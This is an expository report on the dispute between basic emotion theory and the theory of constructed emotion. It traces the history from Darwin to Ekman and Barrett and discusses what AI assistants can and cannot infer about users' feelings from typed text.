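# Basic emotion theory, constructed emotion, and what AI systems should represent about feelings

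## What the dispute is about and why it matters for AI systems

Psychologists have argued since the nineteenth century about what emotions such as anger, fear and joy are. The sharpest disagreement today is between two schools. Basic emotion theorists hold that evolution equipped people with a set of distinct emotions, each with characteristic causes, bodily changes and expressions. Constructed emotion theorists hold that the brain makes each episode of anger or fear afresh, by using learned concepts to interpret signals from the body and the surroundings. The dispute matters to people who build AI systems because the design of an assistant that adapts to its user's feelings depends on assumptions about what a feeling is and how it shows.

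Suppose a user has spent twenty minutes with an assistant on a broken spreadsheet and types "fine, whatever, just fix it". The assistant has only those five words to go on, because it can't see the user's face or hear their voice. The user may be angry, tired or joking, or may write like this to everyone and feel nothing in particular. An assistant designed to treat the line as anger may apologise at length to someone who was only being brisk, while one designed to ignore tone may send another cheerful five-paragraph explanation to someone about to give up.

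### Two accounts of the same message

Keltner and Cordaro (2015), two current defenders of basic emotion theory, describe emotions in *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions* as brief, involuntary states, common to all cultures, that help people deal with problems that mattered in evolution, such as a rival's threat or a child's cry. In such a state, a person's body, thinking and expression change together. The expression shows other people what the person feels and intends, and it has precursors in other mammals. Paul Ekman, the theory's best-known author, drew up criteria for deciding which states qualify. If this account is right, the user either is or is not in a state of anger while typing, and the curt message is one sign of anger. It is probably a weak sign, since the assistant doesn't receive the face, voice and posture that would complete the pattern.

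Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, developed the rival account. Her *The Conceptual Act Theory* (2014) presents an earlier version, in which physical changes in a person and their surroundings become real as fear or anger when someone categorises them with emotion concepts. Memory and perception draw on the same ingredients as emotion, so constructionists expect no brain machinery that serves anger alone. Barrett considers emotions real. In *Hard Feelings*, a 2015 article in The Atlantic, she compares them to money, which has value because people agree that it does. On her account, the user may be in an unpleasant, keyed-up state, and whether it is anger, stress or impatience depends on how the user's brain makes sense of it. Two people could therefore send the same five words with the same racing pulse while having different emotions.

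Some researchers think that the two camps are answering different questions. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025), in *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, sorted the theories by the four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked of any behaviour, including how it evolved and what causes it in the moment. They concluded that basic emotion theorists mostly address how emotions evolved, that constructionists mostly address what causes them in the moment, and that the two camps largely agree on their survival value. The constructionists Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) replied in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* that this proposal misrepresents their theory, because it treats emotions as bodily states for basic emotion theory to explain and leaves constructionists to explain only the feelings that arise from them. They call the two theories "intrinsically irreconcilable", which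 matters to any developer hoping to find a compromise between them.

### From Darwin to the present

Charles Darwin published *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* in 1872. He had planned it as a chapter of *The Descent of Man*, as Louise Barrett of the University of Lethbridge recounts in *Introduction to the special collection* (2022), and it served the same argument, that humans descend from other animals. Darwin held that the chief human expressions are the same throughout the world, and he thought that some of them were leftovers with no present use. In *Reconstructing the Past* (2009), Gendron and Barrett trace the idea that expressions are functional to the psychologist Floyd Allport in 1924, not to Darwin. They doubt that Darwin meant to offer a theory of emotion at all.

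In 1884 William James reversed the usual order of events by arguing that bodily changes come first and that the emotion is the feeling of those changes. He also insisted that the bodily symptoms of anger differ between people and within one person over time. In the 1890s David Irons replied with an argument that is still used. If the bodily changes vary but the emotion is still anger, he argued, then something else must make it anger, namely what the object of the anger means to the person.

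Textbooks usually go on to describe about forty years of little work on emotion under behaviourism, the school that restricted psychology to observable behaviour. Gendron and Barrett dispute this, having found more than 100 works on emotion from 1900 to 1960. They argue that the conventional history omits an entire constructionist tradition, with James among its early figures. But they belong to that tradition themselves, and they acknowledge that other scholars have claimed James for basic emotion theory and for appraisal theory, so it is best to leave open which tradition he belongs to.

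The modern form of basic emotion theory began with Silvan Tomkins in 1962. According to *The Universality of Emotion* (Irish, 2025), Tomkins proposed nine universal emotions, each with an innate "affect program" in the brain that triggers a pattern of motivation, physiology and facial movement. Ekman and Carroll Izard looked for evidence across cultures. Ekman's photographs of posed faces, which he used in studies as far away as Papua New Guinea, made six emotions famous: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise.

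James Russell of Boston College published the best-known critique of those studies in 1994, questioning both the degree of universality and the way the experimenters had people answer. Barrett argued in 2006 that anger, fear and the other proposed basic emotions are not natural kinds, that is, groups whose members share an underlying nature. Meanwhile, basic emotion theorists widened their claims. Ekman's list grew from six emotions to 21. *The expression of awe* (Keltner and Monroy, 2026) treats awe as a distinct emotion that people express through mouth, gaze, voice and head tilt, in patterns with "some degree of universality".

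Surveys of researchers do not settle much of the dispute. Irish cites one in which 88 percent of emotion researchers saw compelling evidence for universals "in any aspect of emotion", a phrase so broad that a constructionist could agree to it. When Izard asked 34 researchers in 2010 to define emotion, he assembled a description from their answers but warned that it was not a definition.

### The working vocabulary

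"Anger" is an emotion category, and one person's anger on one afternoon is an instance of it. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of research on faces, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) point out that hardly any scientist thinks all instances of a category are alike. Scientists disagree about how much the instances vary, in which features, and why.

Affect, the broader term, covers how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels (valence) and how activated or calm they feel (arousal). People have some affect at every waking moment, whether or not they are having an emotion. Anger and tiredness are both unpleasant, but anger usually comes with high arousal and tiredness with low. Someone who is joking may not feel anything unpleasant. An assistant could have fair grounds for guessing that the spreadsheet user feels something unpleasant, but none for choosing between anger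 and tiredness.

An appraisal is a person's evaluation of a situation, for example as unfair, threatening or within their control. Researchers use the word either to describe how a situation feels to someone or to name a mental process that produces the emotion, and Barrett and colleagues distinguish the two uses. They see very little evidence for the causal process, which many appraisal theorists consider central. Appraisals in the descriptive sense are often easier to find in text than emotions are. For example, someone who writes "You've broken this three times now" is stating an appraisal outright.

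Researchers use the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, to study faces without presupposing what they mean. It divides visible movement into action units, such as raising the inner eyebrows (action unit 1) or lowering the brows (action unit 4), each corresponding to a muscle or group of muscles. Coders train for weeks, and experts reach an agreement of about .80 on individual units. The codes describe only movement, so a camera system can register action unit 4 perfectly and still misinterpret it, since people also scowl when they concentrate.

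That next step needs some independent evidence of what the person feels, and this is where the field is weakest. Most studies rely on self-report, the person's own account, but people can lack the words for a feeling or fail to notice that they have one. Researchers disagree about how much such accounts are worth. In *Hard Feelings*, Maria Gendron, then in Barrett's laboratory, calls self-report the gold standard because it makes no assumptions, while Ekman objects that memory for emotion is highly unreliable and says of studies based on it, "I won't read the article". The alternatives are not obviously better. Barrett and colleagues find no bodily or neural measure that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another, so every test of a facial expression ends up comparing the face with the judgement of the participant, an observer or the scientist. In their view, studies that report accuracy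 are measuring agreement. The same applies when a company advertises an AI product's accuracy figure for emotions, and the first thing to ask is whose judgement the product agrees with.

Two kinds of study supply most of the evidence. In a production study, researchers try to bring about an emotion, for instance with a film clip, and record what people's faces or bodies do. In a perception study, they ask people which emotion a face, voice or text conveys. Readers often mistake perception results for production results. Near-universal agreement that a scowling face in a photograph looks angry would not show how often angry people scowl. For the typed message, researchers running a perception study would ask a hundred strangers how "fine, whatever, just fix it" sounds. In a production study, they would ask people who had sent such messages what they were feeling at the time. Strangers' readings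 are much easier to collect, but the strangers could agree almost perfectly and still be wrong about what the senders felt.

### The popular belief and the scientific theory

Much of the public argument about emotion-reading software targets a belief that basic emotion theorists no longer hold, at least in writing. Barrett and colleagues use the term "common view" for the belief that each emotion produces its own facial configuration and that anyone who sees the configuration can identify the emotion. They found it in children's books, advertising, courtrooms and the training of American security agents. At the time of their review, Microsoft's page for its emotion-detection product described the listed emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

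Keltner and Cordaro reject the idea of a one-to-one correspondence between a set of facial movements or vocal cues and every experience of an emotion. They describe "probabilistic associations" instead. For example, most embarrassed people look down, lower their heads and smile awkwardly, but some touch their faces, some shrug and some make a pained noise. They go further in *Debate* by Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues (2015), a published exchange with two critics. There they grant that some emotions have no distinctive facial expression. People can convey gratitude by touch, for instance, but studies have found no facial or vocal display for it. They would also drop the word "basic", which they think now causes more problems than it solves. For the classic emotions, such as anger and fear, they put the correlation between the predicted facial movements and what people say they feel at roughly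 .25 to .40, and call the relationship weak.

Squaring those figures shows that the movements account for between 6 and 16 percent of the variation in reported feeling. Keltner and Cordaro attribute part of this to method, since film clips shown in a laboratory don't frighten people much and people report their feelings late. That is a fair point, and stronger emotions may well show more clearly. But much of the emotion an assistant encounters will be closer in intensity to what people feel watching a film clip than to what they feel in mortal danger.

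The two sides still disagree about why expressions vary. Basic emotion theorists start from a prototype, the typical set of movements for an emotion, and attribute large departures from it to additional influences such as display rules, the social norms about which feelings one may show. Constructionists think that variation is inherent in emotion, because an angry person does whatever suits the situation, and that there is no standard display for norms to distort. Barrett and colleagues also charge that basic emotion research still treats the prototype as a kind of fingerprint. This charge fits poorly with what Keltner and Cordaro write, but better with how the field runs experiments. In a ten-culture study that Keltner and Cordaro describe, participants matched each story to one of four still photographs, and each emotion had one correct display. Barrett and colleagues admit that some of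 their own earlier papers did much the same.

Alan Fridlund, one of the critics in *Debate*, doubts that faces express emotions at all. He thinks they influence what happens next between people, so a smile promotes friendly contact whether or not the person smiling is happy. His position also fits typed text fairly well. "Just fix it" conveys that the spreadsheet user wants a repair without further discussion, regardless of what the user feels. An assistant could act on that without guessing at the feeling. The common view can also be applied to text, as when people assume that "whatever" means annoyance, but we shouldn't expect a word to be a more reliable sign of emotion than a face.

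### Three senses of "represent"

People who ask whether an AI system represents a user's feelings may be asking about the label it outputs, its internal activity or what it tells the user.

The label is the easiest to inspect. A classifier takes the message and returns "anger, 0.8". Barrett and colleagues describe a phone app of this type that detects a frown and labels the user sad, which amounts to a claim about the probability of sadness given a frown. One can check such a label against outside annotators' judgments or the user's own account, and the two checks may give different results.

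Internal activity is harder to examine. As a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Researchers can search these for an emotion vector, a direction in the activity that corresponds to a concept such as anger. An active anger vector does not show that the user is angry, because the model might be processing a story about an angry character or a sentence that only resembles what angry people write. The vector can also be active without any emotion label appearing in the model's output.

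The dispute also matters for what an assistant tells users about their feelings. A user who is told "You sound frustrated" may resent it or may come to believe it. Constructionists should be especially concerned that the user may believe it. In their view, people make their emotions partly by categorising an ambiguous state, so an assistant that supplies the category may help create the emotion.

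A system's emotion label, internal activity and reply may not match in a single exchange. For example, a system might have strong anger-related activity inside it but output no label and reply with only a corrected spreadsheet. Whether that counts as adapting to the user's anger depends on whether the activity changed the reply, which nobody can tell by reading the reply.

Several steps separate the user's feeling from the assistant's response, and an error at one step carries into the next. A person is in some state, and part of it shows in outward signs. Observers judge the signs, developers turn the judgements into training labels, the trained model forms its own internal representation, and the assistant adjusts its reply accordingly. This report looks more closely at each theory, then covers these steps in order.

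## How emotions work according to basic emotion theory

Basic emotion theorists describe an emotion as a short sequence that begins with an event and then runs largely by itself. Paul Ekman's version, which most later researchers build on or dispute, has five steps: the event, a rapid appraisal, the triggering of an "affect program", coordinated changes in the face, voice and body, and some control over what other people can see. For example, when a woman is changing lanes and a van swerves into the same gap, she brakes hard before she has had time to think.

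### From the event to the face

Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, distinguishes two kinds of appraisal. Automatic appraisal takes a fraction of a second, often happens without awareness, and selects a particular emotion. Ekman thought people learn most of what frightens or angers them rather than inheriting it. An object moving fast into someone's field of view may be an exception, so the driver probably didn't have to learn to react to the van. Extended appraisal is slow and conscious. Ekman thought it was common in civilised life, where people often react to words and complicated events. It fits the spreadsheet user reading a third wrong answer better than automatic appraisal does.

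The appraisal triggers the affect program for that emotion, an idea Ekman took from Tomkins. Researchers infer these programs from their supposed effects. Ekman argued that each emotion must have its own pattern of brain activity, but he admitted he was "reaching far beyond the data". Some philosophers now consider the whole idea outmoded. *A New, Better BET* (Hutto, Robertson and Kirchhoff, 2018) replies that the theory needs only minor adjustments to survive that criticism.

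In the driver's case, the program for fear raises her eyebrows and pulls them together, lifts her upper eyelids, tenses the lower ones and stretches her lips. Her facial muscles can start to move within milliseconds. Blood goes to the large muscles, as if she were about to run. Ekman thought that emotions prepare people for dangers their ancestors faced, which could explain why her body prepares to run even though running is no help in a car. He left it to future research whether the body also prepares for flight when a patient hears alarming test results.

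Ekman held that emotions usually last seconds. A driver's heart may pound for longer after a near miss, and he quotes people as saying, "I am no longer afraid but I feel as if I am". When participants told him they had felt an emotion for 15 or 20 minutes, his videotapes showed several separate expressions of it, and he concluded that they had added up a series of short episodes. He classed states that last for hours, such as irritability, as moods. An assistant that labels a user as angry for a whole conversation would, in his terms, be recording a mood or a series of episodes.

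Now suppose the driver's manager is in the passenger seat, and the driver smiles and says it was nothing. She is following a display rule, a norm that can lead people to hide, weaken or exaggerate an expression. In Ekman's original account, display rules take effect after the program has fired but before the facial muscles contract. He thought posture was the easiest to control, then the face, then the voice, and that bodily changes such as heart rate were probably the hardest. So the manager might learn more from a shaky voice than from the smile. Typed words would presumably be easier to control than any of these, since people can reread and delete them.

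### Ekman's criteria and his growing list

In 1992 Ekman listed nine characteristics of basic emotions. He was frank about how much evidence he had for each.

| Characteristic | Ekman's view of the evidence in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Distinctive universal signal | Strong for anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust; weaker for surprise and contempt |
| Presence in other primates | Some similar expressions, but from old and casual observations |
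| Distinctive physiology | Patterns for anger, fear and disgust, perhaps sadness; none found for enjoyment or surprise |
| Distinctive universal causes | Similar across cultures only in the abstract, for example losing someone important |
| Coherence among responses | Contradictory findings |
| Quick onset | Some support from faces and physiology |
| Brief duration | Preliminary support |
| Automatic appraisal | An inference, mainly from the speed of the response |
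| Unbidden occurrence | An interpretation of how emotions feel to people |

Of Ekman's nine characteristics, only the signal, the physiology and the causes distinguish one emotion from another. The other six separate emotions in general from moods, attitudes and personality traits. Ekman did not make any single characteristic the test for a basic emotion. He kept enjoyment on his list even though it lacked a distinctive bodily pattern, because he argued that pleasant situations rarely demand urgent action. Relief, amusement and pride all seemed to share one smile, so he suggested treating them as one family, but only if research found that they also had physiology and causes in common.

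Both the list of basic emotions and the criteria for them have changed over time. In *Inside-Out*, a long critique of the theory, Crivelli and Fridlund found that Ekman published two different lists in 1969, one with six emotions and one with seven. By 1992 he had thirteen established or possible basic emotions, counting enjoyment as one. In 1999 he proposed fifteen, without surprise, and added three criteria he had deliberately left out in 1992: distinctive thoughts, distinctive subjective experience and a distinctive first appearance in childhood. *What is Meant by Calling Emotions Basic* (2011) refers to at least twelve shared characteristics. Crivelli and Fridlund searched for the evidence or arguments behind these revisions and found almost none. This is a serious problem for the criteria, but less serious for the list of emotions, which should grow if researchers find more of them.

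Ekman thought each emotion had a family of related expressions rather than a single face. He and Wallace Friesen described more than 60 expressions of anger, and in all of them the brows come down and together, the upper eyelids rise and the lips tighten. He called these common elements the theme and everything else variations. He attributed the theme to evolution, and the variations to learning, individual biology and the occasion. He also held that the theme is present in every instance and that emotion families do not have fuzzy boundaries, but his successors have given up both claims.

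### The revised theory

Keltner, Sauter and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expression*, present the later version of the theory, and no longer expect most emotional signals to come from the face. They count 24 states that people can convey through the face or body, the voice or touch. Sympathy comes across well in touch and the voice but less well in the face. Embarrassment is nearly impossible to convey by touch, but people reliably recognise it by sight. In the touch experiments, one person put an arm through a curtain and a stranger tried to convey an emotion by touching the arm. The person being touched then chose from 13 answers, and did better than chance for anger, disgust, fear, love, gratitude and sympathy.

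Keltner and colleagues treat the prototype as a centre around which expressions vary. They count a face with pressed lips and unmoving brows as angry, although it doesn't fit Ekman's description of the anger family. They also compare cultural differences in expression to dialects of one language. In a study of 22 emotions in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States, about half of a person's expressive behaviour followed a pattern common to all five cultures, and about a quarter followed a pattern specific to their own culture.

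However, participants in that study heard a story and showed how they would express the feeling in it, without having the emotion themselves. Keltner and colleagues call this a production study, but this report doesn't use the term that way, because people who act out embarrassment may be drawing on a shared idea of what it looks like. The results are good evidence of a common repertoire of signals, but the study didn't measure how often people use that repertoire when they are actually embarrassed. This report covers that question later, with the other measurements of faces and bodies.

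### Semantic space and how to count its dimensions

Alan Cowen, a former doctoral student of Keltner's, took the revision further in *Mapping the passions* (2019), which aims to replace the six categories with a "high-dimensional taxonomy". In what he and Keltner call a semantic space, each experience or expression has a position along twenty or more dimensions, such as fear, relief and amusement. The driver's experience might combine strong fear, moderate relief and a little anger at the van. Continuous gradients connect the categories, for instance from anxiety through fear to horror.

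Cowen and Keltner estimate the number of dimensions by looking for distinctions that different people draw in the same way. Suppose volunteers watch 2,000 video clips and rate each on thirty emotion words. The researchers split the volunteers into two halves and average the ratings within each half, which gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for every clip and a column for every word. They then search for two sets of weights on the words, *a* and *b*, that make the correlation between X*a* and Y*b* as high as possible. This pair defines the first dimension. Each later pair must also maximise the correlation while being uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. The researchers stop counting when further pairs no longer correlate reliably in ratings they held back from the search.

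Suppose volunteers rate clips on only two words, "anger" and "irritation". The ratings have one dimension if the clips differ only in how much of both they evoke, and two if both halves of the volunteers agree that certain clips are more irritating than angering. In 2017 Cowen and Keltner applied this method to 2,185 clips, also compared the ratings with descriptions in the volunteers' own words, and arrived at 27 kinds of emotional experience.

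The number of emotions a study finds depends on the clips, the words on offer, the number of raters and what the researchers want to know. A larger sample of raters can confirm finer distinctions. Keltner and colleagues describe an experiment by Rachel Jack's group in which people judged more than 2,500 animated faces. The judgements supported 25 to 35 distinct states, but also a simpler structure of four patterns that kept their meaning across cultures. The method counts the distinctions that people reliably report, but it can't show that each one has its own evolved mechanism.

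It is debatable whether this still counts as basic emotion theory. Hume AI, the company Cowen co-founded, says in its website summary of semantic space theory that the lack of sharp boundaries is "contrary to basic emotion theory". It also disagrees with the constructionists, because it treats concepts such as anger as more fundamental to experience than valence and arousal. The practical difference for developers is large. A system built on Ekman's early list outputs one of six labels, while one built on semantic space outputs a profile of twenty or more numbers, in which a mixture of fear and relief need not be an error.

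### What an observer should be able to tell

In all these versions, the driver's fear exists whether or not she or anyone else calls it fear, so she could sincerely deny being afraid and be wrong. The signs of fear are evidence of a real state, and an observer who knows them should do better than chance at identifying it. Ekman thought an expression also indicates what caused the emotion and what the person is likely to do next. For example, someone who sees a disgusted face can guess that something offensive is nearby and that the person will turn away from it.

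Ekman thought observers could miss an emotion because it may be too weak to show or the person may suppress it, so a calm face doesn't rule out fear. He considered it safest to infer an emotion when several kinds of response change together, quickly and in an organised way, and when some of the changes are common to all people and some occur in other species. A passenger watching the driver has most of this evidence, while an assistant reading the spreadsheet user's five words has almost none.

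### Could any result count against the theory?

Crivelli and Fridlund argue that basic emotion theorists have two "escape clauses", blends and display rules. If a face combines parts of the anger and fear prototypes, the theorist can conclude that the person feels a blend of both, but often the face itself is the only evidence for the two emotions. If people in some culture do not make the predicted face, or do not match it to the predicted word, the theorist can say that a display rule, or local norm, interfered. Crivelli and Fridlund note that Ekman and his colleagues explained low scores in an early cross-cultural study this way without independent evidence of any such norm, and never considered that display rules might explain high scores too.

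The experiment textbooks usually cite for display rules is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. For his 1972 dissertation, Friesen showed stressful films to American and Japanese students. They watched first alone, then with an experimenter, and finally while the experimenter interviewed them during a replay. According to Crivelli and Fridlund, the two groups' faces differed only during the interview, when the Japanese students smiled over their negative expressions. Ekman repeatedly described just two conditions, alone and in company, and reported that the groups differed in company. He later acknowledged the omitted second condition and suggested that the groups' similarity in it was further evidence of universality. His critics answer that it was a failed prediction, because the experimenter's presence should have been enough to trigger the display rules.

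In 1997 Ekman added that some people may follow display rules even when they are alone. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test because researchers can't assume that expressions made in solitude are free of cultural influence. They need another way to tell which expressions are, and Crivelli and Fridlund know of none.

Defenders reply that this critique is aimed at an old theory about six faces, neglects the work on voice, touch and posture, and puts too much weight on single decisive experiments. They have also quantified some of their claims. The weak correlation between face and reported feeling, which Cordaro and colleagues discuss, could have been zero, and the split between common patterns and local dialects could also have been different. Evidence can overturn these claims, which answers part of the objection, although the theory now predicts much less about any one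 face than it did in 1972.

The theory can also be defended in other ways. Humintell's *The Universality of Facial Expressions of Emotion, An Update* (2021) maintains that no study has ever refuted the link between a "spontaneous, intense, and meaningful emotional reaction" and its matching expression. Unless someone fixes in advance how intense a reaction must be, a defender can dismiss any missing expression as a sign that the reaction was too weak. Similarly, researchers who invoke display rules need to predict which group will hide which feeling, and in whose company, because an explanation added after seeing the results can't be proved wrong by them.

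### Companies with a stake in the answer

Humintell and the Paul Ekman Group both sell training in reading expressions. *Universal Emotions*, a page on the Paul Ekman Group's website, answers the question "What are emotions?" with Ekman's own definition, "a particular kind of automatic appraisal". Customers who read only that page would mistake one side's theory for the settled meaning of "emotion".

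Hume AI sells software that measures expression. In *Are emotional expressions universal?*, an article on the company's website, Brooks (2024) bases the product on the finding that expressions have "largely shared meanings worldwide". He cites the company's own studies, including one with more than 5,000 participants in six countries that identified 28 shared facial expressions. He agrees with the revised theory that faces and emotions don't map one-to-one. But he also describes the Japanese-American experiment as having two conditions, five years after Crivelli and Fridlund published their correction. The company's commercial interest is a good reason to want replications by people who don't sell the measurements, though it doesn't make the research wrong.

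Cowen stopped running Hume AI in January 2026, when he and several engineers left for Google DeepMind as part of a licensing agreement, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). The article put the company's funding at $74 million and its projected revenue for the year at $100 million. TechIntelPro's *Hume AI Names Andrew Ettinger CEO, Expands Partnerships* (2026) describes Google's licence as non-exclusive, so Hume AI can keep selling the technology to others. Hume AI remains independent under Ettinger, and its website now advertises an "Audio Decisions API", which lets developers ask a model any question about a recording.

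## How emotions work according to the theory of constructed emotion

According to constructed emotion theorists, the driver's brain is already predicting what the traffic will do and what her body will need before the van appears, and it adjusts her heart and muscles to suit. When the van swerves, the prediction fails and her brain quickly revises it. The theory holds that her fear forms as her brain draws on similar past experiences to work out what to do and what her pounding heart means, and that she has no fear program for the van to trigger.

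### From the body's energy supply to an emotion

Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, start from the argument that a brain's most basic job is to keep the body supplied with energy, and that it does this by acting before the need arises, which physiologists call allostasis. For example, a sprinter's heart speeds up before the starting gun because waiting until the muscles ran short would be too late.

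To act before a need arises, the brain must predict, which is difficult because it receives only the effects of things, not their causes. A stomach ache may come from hunger, a virus or tomorrow's exam. To decide what to do, the brain reassembles past events that resemble the present one. This produces a set of possible actions, each with the sensations it should bring. For the driver, the set might include braking, swerving and sounding the horn.

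The brain then compares these predictions with input from the eyes and ears and from interoception, the sensing of the body's interior, including the heartbeat, breathing and gut. When the two don't match, the brain can use the difference, called prediction error, to correct its predictions and learn. The brain also gives some signals more weight than others, and it can make a prediction come true by changing the body. Seth and Friston (2016) argue in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* that reflexes bring the body's state into line with what the brain predicts, so a brain that predicts a faster heartbeat will tend to produce one.

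The last step is categorisation. The prediction that best fits the situation gives meaning to the person's actions and sensations. If the brain assembled that prediction from past instances of fear, the whole event is an instance of fear. Those past instances may share no physical features, only something abstract, such as the goal of avoiding harm.

Barrett and Lida propose that the body prepares to act first and that the experience arises from this preparation, which reverses the usual order of events. In Ekman's sequence, the driver appraises the van, the program fires, and then her body prepares to act.

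In the earlier conceptual act theory, people made emotions by categorising their affect, meaning how pleasant (valence) and how activated (arousal) they felt. Barrett and Lida now treat valence and arousal as summaries that the brain computes while constructing an emotion. They object to calling the theory "dimensional", because valence and arousal are never enough to make anger. A program that outputs only those two numbers therefore does not measure emotion as constructionists understand it.

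In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls argues that the emphasis on the body conflicts with the evidence on William James's theory. He proposes instead that emotions are states that rewards and punishments produce. He describes constructed emotion as built from affect and context, which fits the earlier version of the theory better than the current one. But his objection to interoception still applies, because bodily regulation is still central to the theory.

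### One racing heart in three settings

Barrett and Simmons (2015) describe the brain as working in a Bayesian way. Past experience supplies prior probabilities, sensory input constrains them, and the result is a belief about what caused the input. Applied to emotion concepts, this becomes:

P(*c* | *s*, *x*) = P(*s* | *c*, *x*) × P(*c* | *x*) / P(*s* | *x*)

Here *c* is a concept such as fear, *s* is the set of signals, and *x* is the context. P(*c* | *x*) is the prior, or how strongly past experience of similar contexts suggests the concept before the signals arrive. P(*s* | *c*, *x*) is how well the concept predicts those signals in that context. P(*s* | *x*) is how likely the signals are in that context across all the concepts, and dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to one. The left-hand side is the probability of the concept given both the signals and the context.

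Suppose a woman's heart is racing and her brain has only three concepts to choose from: fear, excitement and illness. Fear and excitement each predict a racing heart with probability .8, and illness predicts one with probability .4. These numbers and the priors below are invented.

| Setting | Prior: fear / excitement / illness | With the racing heart: fear / excitement / illness |
|---|---|---|
| Footsteps behind her in an empty car park | .80 / .10 / .10 | .84 / .11 / .05 |
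| Lights going down at a long-awaited concert | .10 / .80 / .10 | .11 / .84 / .05 |
| Third day in bed with a fever | .10 / .05 / .85 | .17 / .09 / .74 |

In the car park, fear gets .8 × .80 = .64, excitement .08 and illness .04. These add up to .76, so the probability of fear is .64 / .76 = .84. Fear is eight times as likely as excitement both before and after the heartbeat is considered, so that ratio comes entirely from the setting. In bed, the racing heart makes fear somewhat more likely, because illness predicts it less well than fear does. This may be how a feverish person comes to be frightened by their own pulse.

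The formula simplifies the theory in an important way by assuming a fixed list of concepts. Barrett and Lida think the brain assembles a category for each occasion, so fear of footsteps and fear of a needle differ from the start. The formula can also mislead, because people normally use Bayes' rule to estimate something that is already the case. This works for illness, since the woman has a virus however her brain interprets her pulse. But on the constructionist account, fear is not already present when the brain categorises a fast heart, a stranger's footsteps and a readiness to run. The categorisation is part of what makes these fear.

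Basic emotion theorists also accept that context matters. In their view, a wrinkled nose means disgust by default but may express anger on someone with balled fists. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett (2022) argues that signals have no default meaning for context to adjust, because a signal gets its meaning entirely from its relation to the signals around it.

### Categories without a common core

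Constructionists borrow their idea of a category from Darwin. He treated a species as a population of individuals that differ from one another, whereas earlier naturalists had treated it as a fixed type. The biologist Ernst Mayr later called this "population thinking". Barrett and Lida apply it to fear, whose instances include fear of starving in the woods, of a bee sting, of rejection by a lover and of accidentally hurting a friend. An angry person, likewise, may scowl, cry, freeze or laugh, and may even enjoy being angry.

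An average of such instances need not match any of them. Barrett and Lida point out that the average American household in 2020 had 2.53 people, though no actual household did. They consider the prototypes of basic emotion theory to be similar fictions, and perhaps stereotypes. Likewise, a pattern that a machine-learning program extracts from many people's data need not occur in any one person's data.

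Barrett and Lida say that asking what makes all these instances fear makes sense only if fear is a type. Instances in one kind of situation share a function, but no feature has to be common to all instances of fear. Frye and Lindquist quote William Hunt, who wrote in 1941 that the only universal element was the word people used to report the emotion.

This makes the theory hard to test. Barrett and Lida ask how far basic emotion theory can be extended before it no longer holds, and their critics can ask the same about constructed emotion. Barrett and Lida argue that most published studies can't rigorously test constructionist ideas because the designs assume emotion types, yet they count the existing evidence as consistent with their theory. Some results would still count against it, such as a bodily or facial pattern that appeared in nearly every instance of fear, whatever the situation,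 and seldom at other times. Purely random variation would also count against it, because they predict that variation follows people's situations and goals.

Degeneracy, a similar but separate idea, means that different physical mechanisms can produce the same result. Different antibodies can bind to the same target, for example, and when researchers disable a gene in laboratory animals, up to 30 percent of the animals may still show the trait that gene was supposed to produce. Barrett and Lida suggest that different sets of neurons could likewise produce the same instance of fear, and that evolution would favour this because it makes a brain more robust to damage. If so, scientists could fail to find a single fear circuit even among people whose fear was identical in every other respect. Barrett and Lida acknowledge that few emotion researchers have studied this possibility.

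### Where the concepts come from

Constructionists think the brain builds emotions from past instances, and that children learn the first ones from other people. A parent might say "you're angry" when a toddler throws a toy and again when the toddler sulks. Hearing the same word both times encourages the child to group two events that look different. Children can learn such groupings quickly. In one line of experiments, they learned new categories for facial movements from as little as 12 minutes of experience.

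Barrett and Lida call the wider process cultural inheritance. Adults' words and actions help to wire children's brains, and those children later do the same for the next generation. On this view, all humans share the ability to build categories, but the emotion categories themselves may differ between cultures. Constructionists regard this as an evolutionary theory, in which culture works alongside genes to pass on what people need to know.

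There is less evidence for the role of words than the theory requires. Van Heijst and colleagues knew of no studies that had tested it on infants. They also describe an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japanese, Thai or German but not in English. Hearing labels for the categories did not help them learn. Barrett, a proponent of the theory, was one of the researchers. The result doesn't settle what happens in infancy, because adults already have hundreds of concepts to work with, but constructionists had reason to expect the labels to help.

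### Constructed does not mean unreal or chosen

Barrett compares emotions to money and describes them as physically real, though in a different sense from the traditional one. Some readers mistakenly take "constructed" to mean imaginary. A dandelion can be a weed in a lawn, a flower in a vase or food in a salad. The plant exists regardless of what anyone thinks of it, and it really is a weed, but only in relation to a gardener's purposes. In the same way, an instance of fear exists in the relation between a brain, a body and a setting.

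People also don't choose their emotions, according to the theory. The brain builds categories automatically and continuously, so the driver could not simply decide to find the van relaxing, just as she could not decide not to understand a sentence in her own language. Emotions can change slowly, however. Someone who moves to another country may learn its emotion concepts over the years, and the theory implies that she would then come to have different emotions.

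### What it means to read someone correctly

Barrett and Lida hold that the goals and values that make a scowl angry exist only in the brain that constructs them. It follows that an observer who judges that someone is angry is right if that person's own brain has categorised the moment as anger. On this view, the observer has agreed with the person, whereas in basic emotion theory the observer has detected anger that is there however the person's brain categorises it.

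Cases where people misname their own feelings are a hard test of the theory. Suppose a man tells his wife through clenched teeth that he isn't angry, then admits an hour later that he was. A basic emotion theorist can say that he was angry all along and noticed late. A constructionist has to choose between two explanations. His brain may have categorised the moment as anger while he denied it, out of pride or inattention. Or his brain may have categorised it as something else, such as tiredness, and later reconstructed the memory as anger. If his wife thought he was angry, she was right under the first explanation, but under the second her judgement matched only his later view. Nothing he says can show which explanation is correct. Barrett and Lida recommend measuring the brain signals that give bodily changes their meaning, which his wife can't do.

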